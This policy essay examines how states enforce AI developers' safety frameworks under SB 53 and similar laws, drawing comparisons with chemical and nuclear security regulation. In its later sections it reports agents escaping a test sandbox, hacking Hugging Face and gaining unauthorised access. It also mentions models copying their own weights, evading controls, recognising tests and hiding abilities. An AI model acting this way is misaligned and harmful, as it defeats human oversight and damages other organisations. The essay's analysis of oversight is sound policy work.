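King and Lenox concluded that industry programmes may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which one scholar judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute had fewer members than Responsible Care, its members competed less with one another, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could act against a plant that ignored it. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from Tuck School of Business, King similarly says that the more effective programmes rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties to check compliance.

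Only a few companies develop frontier AI, but competition among them is not weak. The state laws add some of the missing pressure to follow safety frameworks, since the Attorney General can now sue a large developer that breaks its own framework.

The benefit of making laggards write a framework seems small at present. The five companies that Brookings names as covered by SB 53 had all published one already, and the law covers the six that did not keep their Seoul promise only if they meet its thresholds for computing power and revenue. The five can no longer withdraw their frameworks, however, and they must also write about subjects they might prefer to leave out, such as internal governance. Cohere's voluntary framework, for instance, explicitly sets aside the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or replicating themselves, on the grounds that the research is immature. A large developer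 in California has to address loss of control, because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes it.

The duty to comply probably matters more. xAI had said in its framework that it would share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 in 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Critics could only complain at the time, but under SB 53 a large developer that did the same could face a penalty for departing from its framework and for failing to publish a transparency report. The ban on materially false statements addresses the smoke screen that King and Lenox describe, because a company that falsely claims to follow its framework takes a legal risk as well as a reputational one.

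The laws also make changes to safety frameworks easier to see. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. SB 53 requires companies to publish their reasons for a material change. This will not stop them from weakening their commitments, but journalists and rivals will be able to quote the reasons they give.

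None of this helps much if the developer's commitments are vague. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. If a developer has written that it "may consider" pausing, it will be hard to show that the developer violated its framework by not doing so.

### A reason to promise less

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises also gives it a reason to make fewer of them. Suppose a promise earns a developer trust worth *G*. There is a chance *p* that the developer will later break it, and breaking it would cost *L*. The promise is worth making if

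*G > p × L*

A legal duty to comply raises *L*. This matters most for promises with a high *p*, which tend to be specific and demanding. A developer is unlikely to break a promise to "take safety seriously", but might well break one to wait for four weeks of outside testing before every release.

The table compares a vague promise with a firm one, using invented figures in millions of dollars. Without a law, breaking either promise costs $5 million in lost reputation.

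| | Trust gained | Chance of breach | Net gain without a law | With a $1 million fine | With the fine and $9 million in other legal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vague promise** | 1.0 | 1% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| **Firm promise** | 2.5 | 20% | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 |

If the fine were the only penalty, the developer would still do better with the firm promise. On these figures, it switches to the vague promise once lawsuits, investigations and managers' time would cost it about $2 million on top of the fine. So a $1 million fine may be too small by itself to have much effect on what developers promise, but fear of a long public court case, which a company's lawyers will probably consider, could have a large effect.

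The law could also have the opposite effect by raising *G*. Customers and governments have more reason to believe a promise that a state can enforce, so a careful developer may gain more from making one. Whether this gain outweighs the more serious consequences of a breach depends on whether anyone rewards the developer for the promise.

The history of Responsible Care is mildly reassuring here. As the law came to require most of what the programme had asked for, the association added new requirements, since a programme that only repeated the law did little for its members' reputation. But those laws mostly set their own requirements, and did not fine chemical companies for falling short of what they had volunteered to do. The AI laws do impose such fines, which gives companies a reason to be cautious about what they volunteer.

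Developers also wrote vague and weak promises before they faced any fine. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' voluntary frameworks, and the median score was 18%. xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed SB 53. By then, Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. So if a large developer's framework is vague in 2027, the law may not be the cause.

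A developer can weaken a safety commitment without becoming less safe. For example, it could drop a commitment to four weeks of outside testing and still do the testing. But outsiders could no longer hold it to the commitment, and it could stop whenever testing became inconvenient. Its compliance record would also look better, because there would be fewer commitments it could violate.

Legislators can reduce a developer's incentive to weaken its own safety framework by setting some minimum content in law. New York's requirement for detail is a small step in this direction.

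### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic is a useful test because it has both a voluntary policy and a document written for compliance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy predates the state laws, and the May 2025 version scored highest of the twelve frameworks. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the Responsible Scaling Policy instead because it was more comprehensive.

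A company that wanted to limit its legal risk might put the minimum in one document and its more ambitious promises in another. A simpler explanation is that SB 53 lists ten topics, and a document written to cover them could easily be narrower than a policy the company developed for its own use. The difference between the two documents fits both explanations.

A company may have less reason to abandon its ambitious promises if it can keep them outside the document that the state enforces, but the state then enforces only the less ambitious ones. Assuming that the compliance framework is the one that counts under SB 53, Anthropic would not break the law merely by departing from its wider policy. The policy would still matter legally if the company made false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

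In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company's page *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a comprehensive revision built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. The new version dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

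The reported reason for the change was therefore competition, and the exception for competitors makes that plausible. The race argument explains this episode better than the incentive to promise less does. Fear of penalties might also have played a part, since SB 53 had taken effect less than two months earlier. But if the compliance framework was the enforceable document, removing the pledge to pause would have done little to protect the company from a fine, because the pledge was in the other document, where breaking it carried much less legal risk.

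The episode also shows a limit of turning voluntary frameworks into law. The pledge to pause was one of the strongest promises any developer had made, and the law did not preserve it. Moving the pledge into the compliance framework would have helped only a little, because SB 53 lets a developer rewrite that framework too.

Scoring the frameworks again may provide better evidence. Stelling and colleagues keep their method fixed so that they can track changes over time. If developers covered by the laws made their frameworks vaguer and other companies did not, the incentive to promise less would be a more likely cause. Both groups are so small that the comparison would also need support from the companies' stated reasons for the changes.

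## Security plans for chemical and nuclear sites compared with security for AI models

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. SB 53 and the laws that copy it therefore make each large developer describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models. The US government has also required security plans from chemical and nuclear sites, but officials had to approve each of those plans and then check that the site followed it. The chemical programme ended in 2023. Officials had struggled for years to approve plans, and they never found out how much safer the plans made people.

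### How the chemical programme worked

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007 to stop terrorists from stealing, releasing or sabotaging dangerous chemicals. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed CFATS several times. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018), one of these reviews, describes the steps in the programme.

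The rules listed 322 chemicals and, for most purposes, set a threshold quantity for each. If a warehouse held more than the threshold quantity of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can explode, its owner had to complete an online survey about what it stored, how much and in what conditions. DHS used the answers and other information to score the site's risk, taking account of how vulnerable it was, how much harm an attack could do and how great the terrorist threat was. Most owners had nothing more to do. By February 2018 DHS had assessed 29,195 sites with its latest method, classed 3,500 as high-risk and sorted those into four tiers.

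The owner of a high-risk site had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a site security plan that met 18 standards, covering areas such as fencing, access control, background checks and cybersecurity. DHS called these "risk-based performance standards", though they set levels of protection rather than a limit on harm. The owner chose the measures. On a large campus, for example, an inspector would probably suggest barriers around the chemicals instead of a fence around the whole site. Owners in the two lower-risk tiers could also choose from a list of specific measures, which was less flexible but quicker to approve.

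Before DHS approved a plan, inspectors visited the site to check that the plan was accurate and its measures were good enough. They returned after approval to check whether the owner was carrying it out, and DHS could order corrections if the owner was not. The state AI laws have no equivalent of this approval.

### Slow approvals and doubtful rankings

DHS spent about $442 million on CFATS in its first six financial years and did not begin notifying owners that their plans were approved until December 2012. According to a leaked internal memo from 2011, the programme could not hire people with the right skills, had made plan reviews too complicated and had not yet developed an inspection process. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) estimated that reviewing the roughly 3,120 plans in the queue would take another seven to nine years.

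DHS reduced much of this delay through better management. Its experts reviewed different parts of a plan at the same time instead of one after another, and it updated its guidance and case management system. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2015), the remaining 900 or so plans would take only nine to 12 months. Even at the pace that worried the auditors in 2013, DHS would have reviewed at least 340 plans a year. Eight AI developers would not create a queue like that, although an official would need much longer to judge an AI developer's security than a warehouse's.

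The ranking of sites was a more serious problem. In 2013 DHS was treating every site as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or existing security, and it used no threat data for 90% of the sites it had ranked. It also required owners of sites with toxic chemicals to calculate how far a dangerous cloud could spread, and trusted their figures. GAO estimated that more than 2,700 of about 6,400 such sites (44%) had reported the distance wrongly. One owner reported 0.9 miles, when the distance calculated using DHS's guidance was 2.4 miles.

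When DHS later reassessed sites with a better method, it classed 3,500 as high-risk, including 889 that were already in its system but that it had not previously assigned to a risk tier. Some owners had probably acquired more chemicals in the meantime, but DHS may also have overlooked a substantial number of dangerous sites for years because its data and formula were poor. The state AI laws rely even more on self-assessment, since developers choose their own capability thresholds.

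### What the inspections showed

By February 2015, inspectors had checked 69 sites against their approved plans, and 34 had missed the deadline for at least one measure they had promised. GAO counted 3,553 inspections between late 2013 and May 2018, and only two formal orders to correct a failure to follow a plan.

The two figures count different things, so the second does not necessarily show a great improvement. A site could miss a deadline, get help from an inspector and fix the problem without receiving an order. Officials credited this collaborative approach for the low number of orders. In one of the two cases that led to an order, the plan described a chain-link fence and an alarmed gate around the chemicals, but inspectors found neither. This is good evidence that site visits catch problems a reader of the plan would miss.

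DHS also tried to measure how much security had improved. It gave each plan a score based on its contents, such as the type of fence, and planned to compare the owner's first version with the approved one. GAO objected that this did not measure whether a site had become less vulnerable to attack. It suggested scoring the site's vulnerability at the start and again after inspectors had verified the new measures. DHS agreed to work on this, but pointed out that it is hard to establish how vulnerable a site was before the programme began.

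The programme gave cybersecurity too little attention. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the programme had not updated its guidance on cybersecurity and the other standards for more than ten years. Guidance that old may still be useful for building fences, but it is not useful against hacking, which is most of what AI developers have to guard against.

### The programme ends

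Congress had to renew CFATS periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). The programme's authority expired on 28 July. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that ran the programme, says in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Laws and Regulations* that it can no longer inspect sites or make owners carry out their security plans, even those it had approved.

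Congress had still not revived the programme when auditors reviewed it again in September 2026. GAO's *Chemical Security* reports that the owners of about 3,200 high-risk sites now decide for themselves how much security those sites need. CISA offers voluntary help, but its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

Measuring security at the same sites before and after the lapse could have shown what the programme had been achieving. CISA had made no such assessment by June 2026, and it no longer keeps its old data in a form the auditors could use. So after 16 years of plans and inspections, there is no good estimate of how much CFATS reduced the risk of an attack.

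Chemical companies told the auditors that they most missed help with checking staff for links to terrorism. CISA had been vetting about 500,000 people at a cost of roughly $500,000 a year. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 people on the government's terrorist watchlist. The companies cannot check staff against the watchlist themselves because they have no access to it. The auditors recommended a voluntary version of the programme, and DHS rejected the recommendation.

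This complicates the usual case for planning mandates, which assumes that the firm knows more than the government. A chemical company knows its buildings and staff, but the government knows more about who might attack. The same is true of an AI developer, which can check an applicant's references but not whether the applicant has been recruited by a foreign intelligence service. A good security mandate would have to share some of the government's knowledge with firms as well as use what firms know.

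### Nuclear plants and mock attacks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines a "design-basis threat", which describes the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defend against, including their equipment and tactics. The operator then writes a plan for its own site, covering barriers, guards and the response to an attack. It writes a separate cyber security plan for the digital systems that matter to safety and security. The NRC must approve both plans.

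The NRC then tests the defences in "force-on-force" exercises. A mock attack team with the abilities described in the design-basis threat tries to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, while the plant's guards try to stop it. The NRC has run these exercises since 1991. It used to hold them at each plant every eight years, and changed this to every three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

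The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the results for 2025, which include two facilities that handle highly enriched uranium:

| | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Security inspections | 162 |
| Problems found | 64, of which 62 were in the least serious categories |
| Mock attacks completed | 33 |
| Defence effective | 30 |
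| Defence marginal | 1 |
| Defence ineffective | 2 |

Inspectors found 48% fewer problems than in 2024, but this is weak evidence of better security because the NRC also carried out fewer inspections and changed how it did them. The mock attacks are more informative because they test whether guards could stop a determined team, which counting fences or approved plans can't show. Their value still depends on whether the NRC described the likely attacker correctly, and they don't show how much of the guards' success came from having an approved plan.

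According to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), plant operators will run the exercises themselves after 2028. The NRC will still choose the target but will otherwise mostly observe, and it will stop labelling results "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, argues that operators will make the scenarios more realistic, since "they know their facilities better than we do", and that both sides will learn more if nobody is trying to win. He may be right about the learning, but without the labels, Congress and the public will lose the simplest measure of whether the defences work.

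The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also cutting routine security inspection from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, and will inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two. In June it proposed wider changes to its security rules, in line with an executive order on reforming the agency, and described them in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) as a move from prescriptive to performance-based rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes would let owners weaken protection to save money. Performance-based rules need good tests of performance, so it seems unwise to give operators more freedom while making the tests less independent.

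### What the AI laws ask for

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to describe its cybersecurity practices as well as its protection of unreleased weights, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. Neither law names an attacker that the developer must be able to stop, so a developer with mediocre security could comply. However, the definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from storing a model, so a developer that assesses its risks properly should consider theft.

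The EU code goes further by requiring a signatory to set a security goal that states which attackers it intends to resist, including insiders and outside groups that do not work for a state. The code also lists objectives, such as tracking every copy of the weights, limiting who can reach them and screening staff who have access. Signatories may choose how to meet these objectives. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

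| | Chemical sites (until 2023) | Nuclear plants | State AI laws | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who defines the threat?** | DHS, through attack scenarios and risk tiers | NRC | The developer | The signatory, with some attackers it must include |
| **Who approves the plan?** | DHS, after a visit | NRC | Nobody | Nobody in advance, though the AI Office can question it |
| **Who tests the defences?** | DHS inspectors | NRC inspectors and mock attackers; operators will lead the exercises after 2028 | The developer; in Illinois an auditor checks compliance | The signatory, with outside reviewers where appropriate |
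| **What stays secret?** | Plans and most site data, even from many local officials | Details of weaknesses; the NRC sees them | Whatever the developer can justify redacting | The full framework, which goes to the AI Office |

### A scale for AI security

The closest thing to a design-basis threat for AI comes from RAND, an American research institute. In 2024 it published a report on securing model weights that identified 38 ways to steal them and proposed five levels of security. Each level is meant to stop a particular class of attacker most of the time.

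| Level | Attacker | Rough budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

A legislature could use this scale without prescribing any technology. For example, it might require level 3 for models that could help with biological weapons and let developers decide how to reach it. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework already recommends RAND levels for particular dangerous capabilities.

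Developers publish some information about their current security. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stronger protection for the weights of its Claude Opus 4 model, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. It described more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the files are so large, the limit slows a theft and gives the developer time to notice. Copying a terabyte of weights at ten megabits a second, for example, would take about nine days.

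A company's descriptions of its own controls don't show whether a skilled attacker would get past them. The NRC's exercises are better evidence about security at reactors than such descriptions can be about security at AI developers. A company also can't be expected to reach Level 5 alone. RAND thought it would take years of work and help from national security agencies.

Nuclear Regulatory Commission rules have long excused reactor operators from defending against an attack by a foreign enemy state, on the view that this is the military's job. AI regulation can't set state attackers aside in the same way, because a foreign state is perhaps the most likely thief of a frontier model and can try without sending anyone across a border. If the developer isn't expected to stop such a thief, the government has to help.

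### Where the comparison is useful

Like enriched uranium, model weights are dangerous, held by a small number of organisations, and something others would like to steal. The NRC carried out 18 exercise inspections in 2025 on a three-year cycle, which suggests that it covers about 50 sites. If the NRC can arrange mock attacks at that many sites, a regulator could arrange them at eight AI developers. The regulator could also run them more often, because hired hackers can test a network without months of preparation or the risk of gunshot injuries.

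Outside testing is also more important for security than for pollution control, because a thief looks for weaknesses that engineers missed. Suppose a developer has ten systems through which someone could reach its weights, and each has a 10% chance of failing when tested. A plan reduces that chance to 1% for nine of them. If problems struck the ten systems at random, the average chance of failure would fall from 10% to 1.9%, but a thief who found the tenth system would still have a 10% chance of getting in.

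Bennear's finding that planning reduced average releases is a poor guide to what a security plan would achieve. A pollution plan works well if it finds most of the leaks, but an attacker may need only one weakness, so a security plan that finds most of them may be nearly useless. The people who wrote the plan are also badly placed to spot what they overlooked.

AI law might also borrow a liability rule from nuclear law. Kierans and colleagues point out that nuclear operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate, and argue that AI companies should be too. This would give a developer more reason to pay for controls that protect the public more than the company. But nuclear law also caps what operators can owe for an accident, so others would bear part of the cost of a nuclear disaster.

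### Stolen copies and busy researchers

A chemical site can discover a theft by noticing that a drum is missing, and facilities that handle enriched uranium keep careful accounts of their material so that they can notice a loss. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself, from access logs or unusual network traffic, and may never find out. Police can also recover a stolen drum, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file. The theft matters somewhat less over time as newer models overtake the stolen one, but the stolen model remains as dangerous as it was on the day it was taken.

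Access to model weights is also harder to restrict. On the figures above, CISA was vetting about 150 people for each high-risk chemical site, and the number of staff who work with a developer's weights may be no larger. But a researcher who can read the weights may be able to copy all of them, while a chemical worker can't carry away a full storage tank. Developers can reduce this risk by letting researchers run experiments on a model through a restricted interface that doesn't let them copy the files. Such interfaces slow some work down, so researchers will ask for exceptions. If managers grant most of those requests, a strict plan could become quite loose in practice, so a reviewer should look at the exceptions as well as the rule.

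### What to publish

A published safety framework helps outsiders compare developers, but publishing security measures in detail would also help thieves. SB 53 lets developers redact those details and doesn't give the state a general right to read them. Reactor operators disclose less to the public than AI developers do, but the NRC sees everything, and keeping a plan from the public is much easier to defend when a competent official can read all of it.

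The NRC also shows that a regulator can publish inspection results without revealing specific weaknesses. It reports how many problems inspectors found and how serious they were, but withholds the details of the worst ones. An AI regulator could similarly publish which RAND level each developer aims for, who tested its defences and how many tests the developer failed. This would carry some risk, because a criminal group could learn that one developer had reached only level 2. The regulator could reduce that risk by waiting to publish until the developer had fixed the problem.

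CFATS shows the danger of too much secrecy. GAO interviewed 15 local emergency planning committees, and 11 did not know which sites in their area the programme covered. Thirteen had no access to the programme's data in the DHS system meant to share it with them. Aluminium powder, one of the chemicals covered, gives off flammable gas when wet, so firefighters who don't know it is there could make a fire worse by using water. Fifteen committees out of more than 3,000 are a small sample, but DHS accepted that information was not reaching some local officials.

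The AI equivalent would be the theft of a model that is good at hacking. Hospitals, banks and power companies would want to know at once so they could strengthen their defences. Under the state laws, the developer would not have to report the theft to anyone until it had caused death or injury.

### When the asset can act

An AI agent may look for ways around the controls on it, as OpenAI's agents did before they broke into Hugging Face. Security plans for chemical and nuclear sites have no exact equivalent, because the materials they protect can't act on their own, although the threat from insiders comes close. Like an insider, an agent often has legitimate access to the developer's systems, but it works much faster than a person and can run as many copies at once.

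Some security measures work against both people and AI models. For example, a limit on outgoing data slows down both a human thief and a model that is copying its own weights. Other measures cannot be applied to models in the same way. No watchlist covers AI models, and the closest equivalent to a background check is to test the model, which may recognise that it is being tested.

A design-basis threat for AI would therefore have to include the developer's own models, and someone would have to revise it whenever a more capable model was ready for internal use. Officials could use intelligence reports to describe human thieves, but they would depend on the developer's test results to describe the models.

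## Enforcing a plan that the developer wrote

To penalise a developer for breaking its safety framework, a state has to show what the framework promised, that the promise was definite, and that the developer broke it. Regulators usually write the rules themselves and can choose words they know how to enforce, but here the developer wrote them, perhaps with a lawsuit in mind. A watchdog group alleged a breach of SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI after its agents attacked another company, but it brought its claims under much older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition.

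### A vague promise and a precise one

In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and classed it as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it needed the safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had given the same interpretation in the safety report it published with the model.

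If the state had sued, the two sides would first have disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, with the state quoting the framework and OpenAI citing its explanation in the safety report. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later, so on the day a model is released, outsiders may not know which rule applies. OpenAI said, however, that it was only clarifying the old rule.

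They would also have disagreed about whether the promise was definite. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents, and a judge might agree with him. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against its drafter, which would help the state, but they also hesitate to punish people under a rule that gave no clear warning, which would help the developer. It is not clear which approach a court would take to a safety framework.

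On OpenAI's reading, the state would then have had to prove that the model could work alone for long periods. Nolan reports that OpenAI has no definitive way to measure this and relies on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on tests of autonomous work. A court would have needed expert witnesses to settle the question, and the state's experts might have needed access to the model.

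xAI's promise to share evaluation results, which the company made in its own framework, would be much easier to enforce. An investigator can look for the results and see whether they are there. If such a promise also names a deadline, the company has almost nothing left to argue about.

OpenAI has made another promise that an investigator could check. It signed a binding agreement with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. Under the agreement, an internal committee reviews the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). An investigator could ask for the committee's records on any model, but the committee could keep good records and still approve a dangerous model. The promises that are easiest to enforce tend to be about procedure,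 and a developer can keep all of them without reducing risk much.

Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and as of mid-November 2026 it does not appear to have brought any case seeking a penalty under SB 53. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers only in August, so it has had little time to use them.

### Who keeps a promise to self-regulate

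The most relevant evidence on when firms keep such promises again comes from pollution regulation. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. They asked when facilities that had formally committed to regulate themselves went on to improve their compliance.

Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can make use of an organisation's own sense of what is right but cannot replace deterrent enforcement.

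Close surveillance helped while explicit threats did not. A manager who commits under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, and the commitment achieves that by itself. Surveillance continues afterwards, so the manager has a reason to keep the promise. Another possible explanation is that facilities that volunteered without a threat were keener from the start, which is hard to rule out because the facilities chose whether to commit. The result on surveillance does fit Bui and Kapon's finding that penalties worked mainly where officials could check plants' figures.

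The state AI laws threaten developers with fines but provide for almost no routine inspection, which is nearly the reverse of the combination that Short and Toffel found effective. In 2025, Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). These specialists should help his office understand the evidence it obtains, but a few investigators acting on complaints would not provide regular inspection.

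The finding on poor compliers also suggests that a planning mandate would have the least effect on the most careless AI developers. But the study should apply only partly to AI, because the Clean Air Act gave inspectors outside standards to enforce. A state official who watched an AI developer closely would still mostly be comparing its conduct with the developer's own framework.

### The attack on Hugging Face

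In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment that should have been isolated, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. It later called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

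California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. At the end of that month, his office announced that it had served a subpoena on OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The office sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes some protections while training and experimenting with models, and that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. According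 to the complaint, OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

The complaint also alleges that agents gained unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases with health information, and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But International Business Times UK points out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) that these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

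OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he says the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address such behaviour, citing its technical report, an independent report and stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

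### What the state claims and what it wants

The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The state also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. It argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. In its press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office says the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

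The state has sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits it gained through the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The order would require monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

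In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says OpenAI answered the office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows how much an enforcer depends on the developer for evidence. SB 53 gives the state no general right to read an unredacted framework or the logs that would show whether staff followed it. A state can ask a court to make a company answer demands for information, as Arizona's Attorney General did with the gaming company Roblox in October 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). But an AI developer may have replaced the model before the documents arrive.

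### Where SB 53 fits in

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" practices, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. But the state is asking for $2,500 per violation under the Unfair Competition Law, when the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, so the size of the fine was probably not its main concern.

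The older laws on nuisance and deception have some advantages over SB 53 in this case. Under SB 53, the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a promise in its framework, made a false statement about catastrophic risk or violated one of the law's reporting duties. A nuisance claim concerns the danger itself, whatever the framework contains. A deception claim can use any public assurance, including a blog post.

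SB 53 also covers only very severe risks. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars of damage from the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. The penalty clause of SB 53 provides for a fine, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change what it does.

OpenAI's own plans still matter in the lawsuit. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of its safety framework, the alleged failure could be a breach of SB 53. In the lawsuit, the allegation supports the claim that OpenAI's assurances to the public were misleading. A prosecutor can therefore use a written plan as evidence even if nobody enforces the planning mandate. Voluntary frameworks can serve the same purpose, but SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework.

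The lawsuit is only weak evidence that SB 53 is hard to enforce. Bonta may still bring a case under it, and prosecutors generally choose the claims they think they can win. But the main claims in the first large case about a frontier developer's safety practices were not brought under SB 53, which is a little disappointing because the law targets those practices.

Others have also relied on general laws. Florida's suit over the marketing of ChatGPT draws on consumer protection, public nuisance and OpenAI's duty of care, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants* reports that on 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law. Private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalty. Instead, the nonprofits argue that the companies violated the state's public policy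 of promoting safe frontier AI, as Athrappully (2026) reports in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. They want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any model more capable than each company's current best. That limit would be much stricter than any a legislature has passed, and a judge may be reluctant to impose it.

### Fines and revenue

Anthropic is a convenient example because it has published its accounts, as it plans to sell shares to the public. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $4.59 billion in all of 2025. The 2026 figure averages about $122 million a day, or $5.1 million an hour. The table shows how long a company with that revenue would take to earn the amount of each maximum penalty.

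| Law | Maximum penalty | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation by each defendant | 2 seconds |
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 12 minutes |
| Later violations in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 35 minutes |
| EU AI Act, based on 2025 revenue | About $138 million | 27 hours |

New York's original maximum of $30 million would have taken about six hours to earn. The EU AI Act bases its maximum fine on the company's revenue in the previous year. If Anthropic earned roughly $17 billion in the last quarter of 2026, as it did in the third, its maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion. The state maximums do not depend on revenue, so they matter more to smaller companies. A developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million would take about 17 hours to earn $1 million.

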